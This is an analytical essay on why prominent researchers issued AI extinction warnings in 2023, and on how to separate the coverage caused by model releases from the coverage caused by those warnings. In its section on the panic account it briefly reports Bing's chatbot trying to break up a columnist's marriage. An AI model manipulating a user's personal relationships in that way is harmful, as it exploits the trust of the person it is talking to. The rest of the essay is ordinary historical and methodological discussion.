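- Identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then pool the results by copying their connection strengths. He estimated that they share trillions of bits a second, while people manage hundreds.

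Hinton said the last of these had convinced him "a couple of months ago", which would be early March. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, instead placed the change in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more data. TIME's profile of Hinton describes a "slow eureka moment" during February 2023. Nearly all of these dates fall before GPT-4's launch on 14 March.

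He did talk about GPT-4 after he resigned, telling the BBC that it "eclipses a person" in general knowledge (Fortune, 2023) and that the rate of progress was a reason to worry. He had probably reached his conclusion by then, and GPT-4 was an example the audience would recognise.

PaLM, the first system on Hinton's list, complicates the "through experts" diagram because it was not a capability release. Hinton could use it through his job at Google, which he praised in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) for having held back its chatbots. An analyst who compared his warning only with public launches would miss PaLM. The diagram fits Hinton better if it starts with AI progress in general, including progress the public could not yet see.

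Hinton had also expressed some concern long before, and by 2023 he had mainly changed his estimate of how soon the problem would arrive. At a Royal Society conference in 2015, he told The New Yorker that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He also feared that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, but he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". In May 2023 he made much the same argument about control to Lazarus, with the same example of a mother and her baby, but now thought that AI might become smarter than people in 20 years, or even five. He admitted that he had "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's survival until then.

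There is little sign that the pause letter prompted Hinton to speak out. He told Metz that he had not wanted to criticise companies publicly until he had quit, and he told Amanpour and Company that the demand for a pause was "completely unrealistic", though perhaps a sensible way to get media attention. He told Lazarus that he left because of his age, his wish to praise Google credibly and the self-censorship that comes with working for any organisation. He gave notice in April, soon after the letter came out, so it could have encouraged him, but he did not mention it among his reasons for leaving.

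### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio fits the "through experts" diagram much better. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood the argument but thought the danger was far in the future. His public work before 2023 dealt with other harms, such as discrimination, and he favoured a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he had also discussed the concentration of power in a small group.

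When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He had spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of when AI would reach human level from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

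Bengio's concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, and he signed the pause letter on 29 March, 119 days after ChatGPT's launch. A release can therefore lead an expert to issue a warning months later, a delay far too long for an event study to detect. TIME's profile of Bengio describes a more dramatic start, a "visceral" reaction when he first encountered ChatGPT, but also reports that he took all winter and much of spring to adjust.

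Hindsight may have slightly altered his account. He mentions AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent able to act online, when explaining his alarm, but it came out on 30 March, the day after he signed the pause letter. He also says that a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May clearly explained why digital systems would surpass people. This is some evidence that one expert influenced another, although the talk came too late to explain his signature.

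Other prominent signatories were already concerned about AI risk before GPT-4. Russell, who helped with the pause letter, was arguing in 2015 that the field should take the danger seriously. New systems may have given him a larger audience.

### How the extinction statement came about

The idea for the extinction statement came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who had worried about extinction for a decade. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he discovered deep learning through Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and then went to study under Bengio. He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction was taboo and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

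Three weeks after news of the pause letter, he was still asking why more experts weren't speaking up. Krueger (2023), in *Facing ai extinction*, wrote that the White House press secretary had been unable to suppress her laughter when a reporter asked about AI killing everyone. The pause letter had evidently not made the subject respectable everywhere. (When the question came up at the White House again in the week of the extinction statement, nobody laughed.)

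The Center for AI Safety wrote its statement to be easy to sign. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was meant to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The pause letter had called for a pause, a fallback moratorium, shared safety protocols and at least seven kinds of governance measure, so anyone who disliked one of them had a reason not to sign.

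In Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Hendrycks explained that the organisers chose the word "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean a lot of things to different people, and they wanted to make clear that they were not talking about damage to the economy.

They showed the statement first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the major laboratories, where some employees signed. Of the spring's events, Hinton's resignation from Google and the statement are the most clearly linked. He had said that he would not criticise companies until he had quit, and less than a month after he quit, his name was at the top of the list of signatories. But he might have been able to sign without resigning, since executives who still worked at Google and Google DeepMind also signed.

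There seems to be no full count of how many people signed both the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but the overlap appears limited, judging by the best-known signatories. Fortune (2023) and The Decoder named nine well-known people in their reports on the pause letter. Three of them (Bengio, Russell and Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI) are among the 50 leading names on the statement, but Musk, Wozniak and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are not. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed both the statement and a different warning, which 19 leaders of the field's main academic society published in early April.

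The newcomers' signatures on the extinction statement may not show that the pause letter made it safer for others to speak, because the statement, unlike the letter, did not call for a pause. Hinton thought a pause was unrealistic, and the heads of the leading laboratories would have been asking themselves to stop work. They might have signed the extinction statement in March if it had been offered then.

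### A cascade, or people saying what they already thought?

Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said people wrongly believed that there were only a handful of "doomers", when many would privately express concern. The statement's preamble also describes such concerns as difficult to voice, and says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.

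If Hendrycks was right, the signatories were disclosing views they had formed independently. That would count against an informational cascade, in which people form a belief by watching others. It would not rule out a reputational cascade, because someone can reach a belief alone and still wait for others to speak before stating it.

The 350 signatures would be much stronger evidence of the risk if each person had judged it separately than if most had deferred to Hinton. The truth is probably in between, since many of them had read the same books and tried the same chatbots.

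In Granovetter's example, a riot ended with one broken window because nobody was willing to be second. This helps to explain why a joint statement could work where individual warnings had not. If an organiser had privately asked all 100 people whether they would act if the rest did, every one of them could have said yes, because even the most cautious needed only 99 others to join. Publishing hundreds of names at once has a similar effect. Nobody has to be the second to speak, and the public suddenly sees many people agree, even if no private opinion has changed.

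Hendrycks had an interest in this interpretation, because an advocate benefits from appearing to reveal a silent majority. Krueger gave mixed explanations for the silence. He told the committee that people feared for their careers, which fits a reputational cascade. But he also said that nobody was really thinking about extinction when he entered the field, and in April 2023 he described AI researchers as often ignorant of the arguments. People who had never considered the danger had no hidden opinion to disclose, so something else must have persuaded them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded Bengio, who had at least read the arguments.

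Emails or conversations from before March 2023, and the order in which people signed, would settle much of this. If early signers had raised the subject for years and late signers had never mentioned it until they saw Hinton's name, both kinds of cascade would be plausible. For now, the evidence best fits Russell and Krueger disclosing concerns they already held, and Hinton and Bengio changing their minds.

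Whether or not the signatories influenced one another, it was still easy to disagree with them publicly. In June 2023, Yann LeCun called the alarm "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time", according to Heaven.

### The panic account

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues in Techdirt's *2023* that press competition and well-funded advocacy turned a fringe belief into a panic. She rejects the idea that experts simply told the public what they had learned.

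Weiss-Blatt's account begins with the products. Early stories about ChatGPT and image generators were about copyright and cheating at school. In February 2023 Microsoft and Google launched rival chatbots amid utopian promises, which she thinks encouraged equally exaggerated fears. The turning point was a column by Roose, who later broke the news of the extinction statement. He described a disturbing conversation in which Bing's chatbot tried to break up his marriage. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the column one of the most-read stories in New York Times history. After that, she writes, outlets competed to publish the most outlandish claims. Opinion pages filled with predictions of doom, TIME put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June, and politicians took up the theme.

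By her figures, Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, and its organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014.

Much of this is persuasive. Competition between newsrooms can make coverage lead to more coverage, and two organisations with staff, contacts and money were ready to supply famous names. Weiss-Blatt's turning point also came before GPT-4 and both of the spring's open letters, so a count that starts on 14 March would leave it out.

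Her argument is weaker on timing. The funding had averaged about $55 million a year for nine years, and the total does not separate publicity from technical research. Money may explain why the advocates were prepared in 2023, but not why the press had covered them so much less before. Her account also needs the new releases, because the turning point she chose depended on one. Roose could not have written his column without a chatbot capable of that conversation.

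The organisers and signatories would dispute the word "panic" too. Bengio described months of reluctant rethinking, and said it was painful to think that his own work might have been destructive. Weiss-Blatt could still be right, since sincere people can take part in a panic. She noted that many who signed the pause letter did not believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

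### Did executives sign for commercial reasons?

Some critics thought the companies were using the warnings as advertising, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, "It's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." In the same article, media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to people shouting "hold me back!" and said they were bluffing.

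Others saw the warnings as an attempt to shape the law. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". It also cites Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who argued that executives who wanted a pause could have ordered one themselves. This objection is strong against the extinction statement but much weaker against the pause letter, because few people at the leading laboratories signed the letter.

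Some of the warnings had a plausible commercial motive. Altman supported a government licence for makers of the largest models, which would cost a small competitor proportionally more than it would cost OpenAI. The pause letter could instead have served smaller AI companies, which stood to gain time if the leaders stopped for six months. Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who both signed it, ran such companies.

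The signatories' best defense is that only 20 of the 50 leading names on the extinction statement listed an AI developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, as their affiliation. The other 30 included a climate campaigner, a congressman and many professors. Academics have interests of their own, such as research funding, but they gain nothing from keeping competitors out of the chatbot market. Hinton also answered Whittaker's point, though not in reply to her. He told Lazarus that once Microsoft had OpenAI's chatbot, Google had "no choice" but to release its own, and that if the West paused, China would not. An executive could sincerely fear the race and still see no use in being the only one to leave it.

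Hendrycks responded to the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by saying that society should deal with both. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased hype or investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused the investment and faster AI development had caused the concern. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, but this explanation is reasonable. It would also mean that warnings and hype appeared linked because they had a common cause.

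Even if the executives' warnings were wholly cynical, they would still be linked to the model releases. Executives had a reason to influence regulation in May because governments had begun to discuss it, largely in response to ChatGPT and its successors.

The public may also have influenced the experts, a possibility that none of the three diagrams shows. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety said the statement affirmed "growing public sentiment", and cited the poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future. A single poll can't show growth, but the organisers clearly saw public concern as a reason for experts to speak.

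### What this means for measuring the effects

An event study of Hinton's resignation would credit the whole increase in coverage after 1 May to Hinton. That is reasonable if the question is what his announcement added. It is misleading if the question is how much attention new AI systems generated, because some of that attention arrived through him. When a warning adds the same amount of coverage with or without the release,

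total effect of a release = direct effect + (increase in the chance of a warning × effect of the warning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release directly produces 300 articles, a warning produces 1,000, and the release raises the chance of the warning that spring from 20% to 70%. The release's total effect is then 300 + 0.5 × 1,000, or 800 articles on average, but an event study would count only the 300 direct ones.

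The estimate that the warning added 1,000 articles, given that the release had already happened, is still correct. But adding the release's 800 would give 1,800, when the two together produced only 1,300. Some articles needed both the release and the warning, so the sum counts them twice. Percentage shares for "releases" and "warnings" have the same problem.

A release can also make a warning more newsworthy. If the same warning would have produced only 400 articles without the release, the expected total is 300 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,000 articles with the release and 0.2 × 400 = 80 without it. The release's total effect rises to 920 articles, although the chart of daily coverage doesn't change.

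Nobody knows how likely each warning would have been without GPT-4, but the first-hand accounts suggest that GPT-4 made a large difference to the pause letter, a smaller one to Bengio, whom ChatGPT had already unsettled, and very little to Hinton's beliefs. The correction for the influence of new models should therefore be largest for coverage of the pause letter. For Hinton, most of the correction should be credited to earlier systems, including one the public had not used.

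Warnings can still affect what the coverage is about, and when. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with exam results, and journalists could have gone on writing about exams, jobs and cheating. Hendrycks and his colleagues chose the word "extinction" and the day hundreds of well-known people would endorse it. If the share of AI stories that mentioned extinction jumped on 30 May, the jump would be mostly due to their statement, even if so many people were reading about AI because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.
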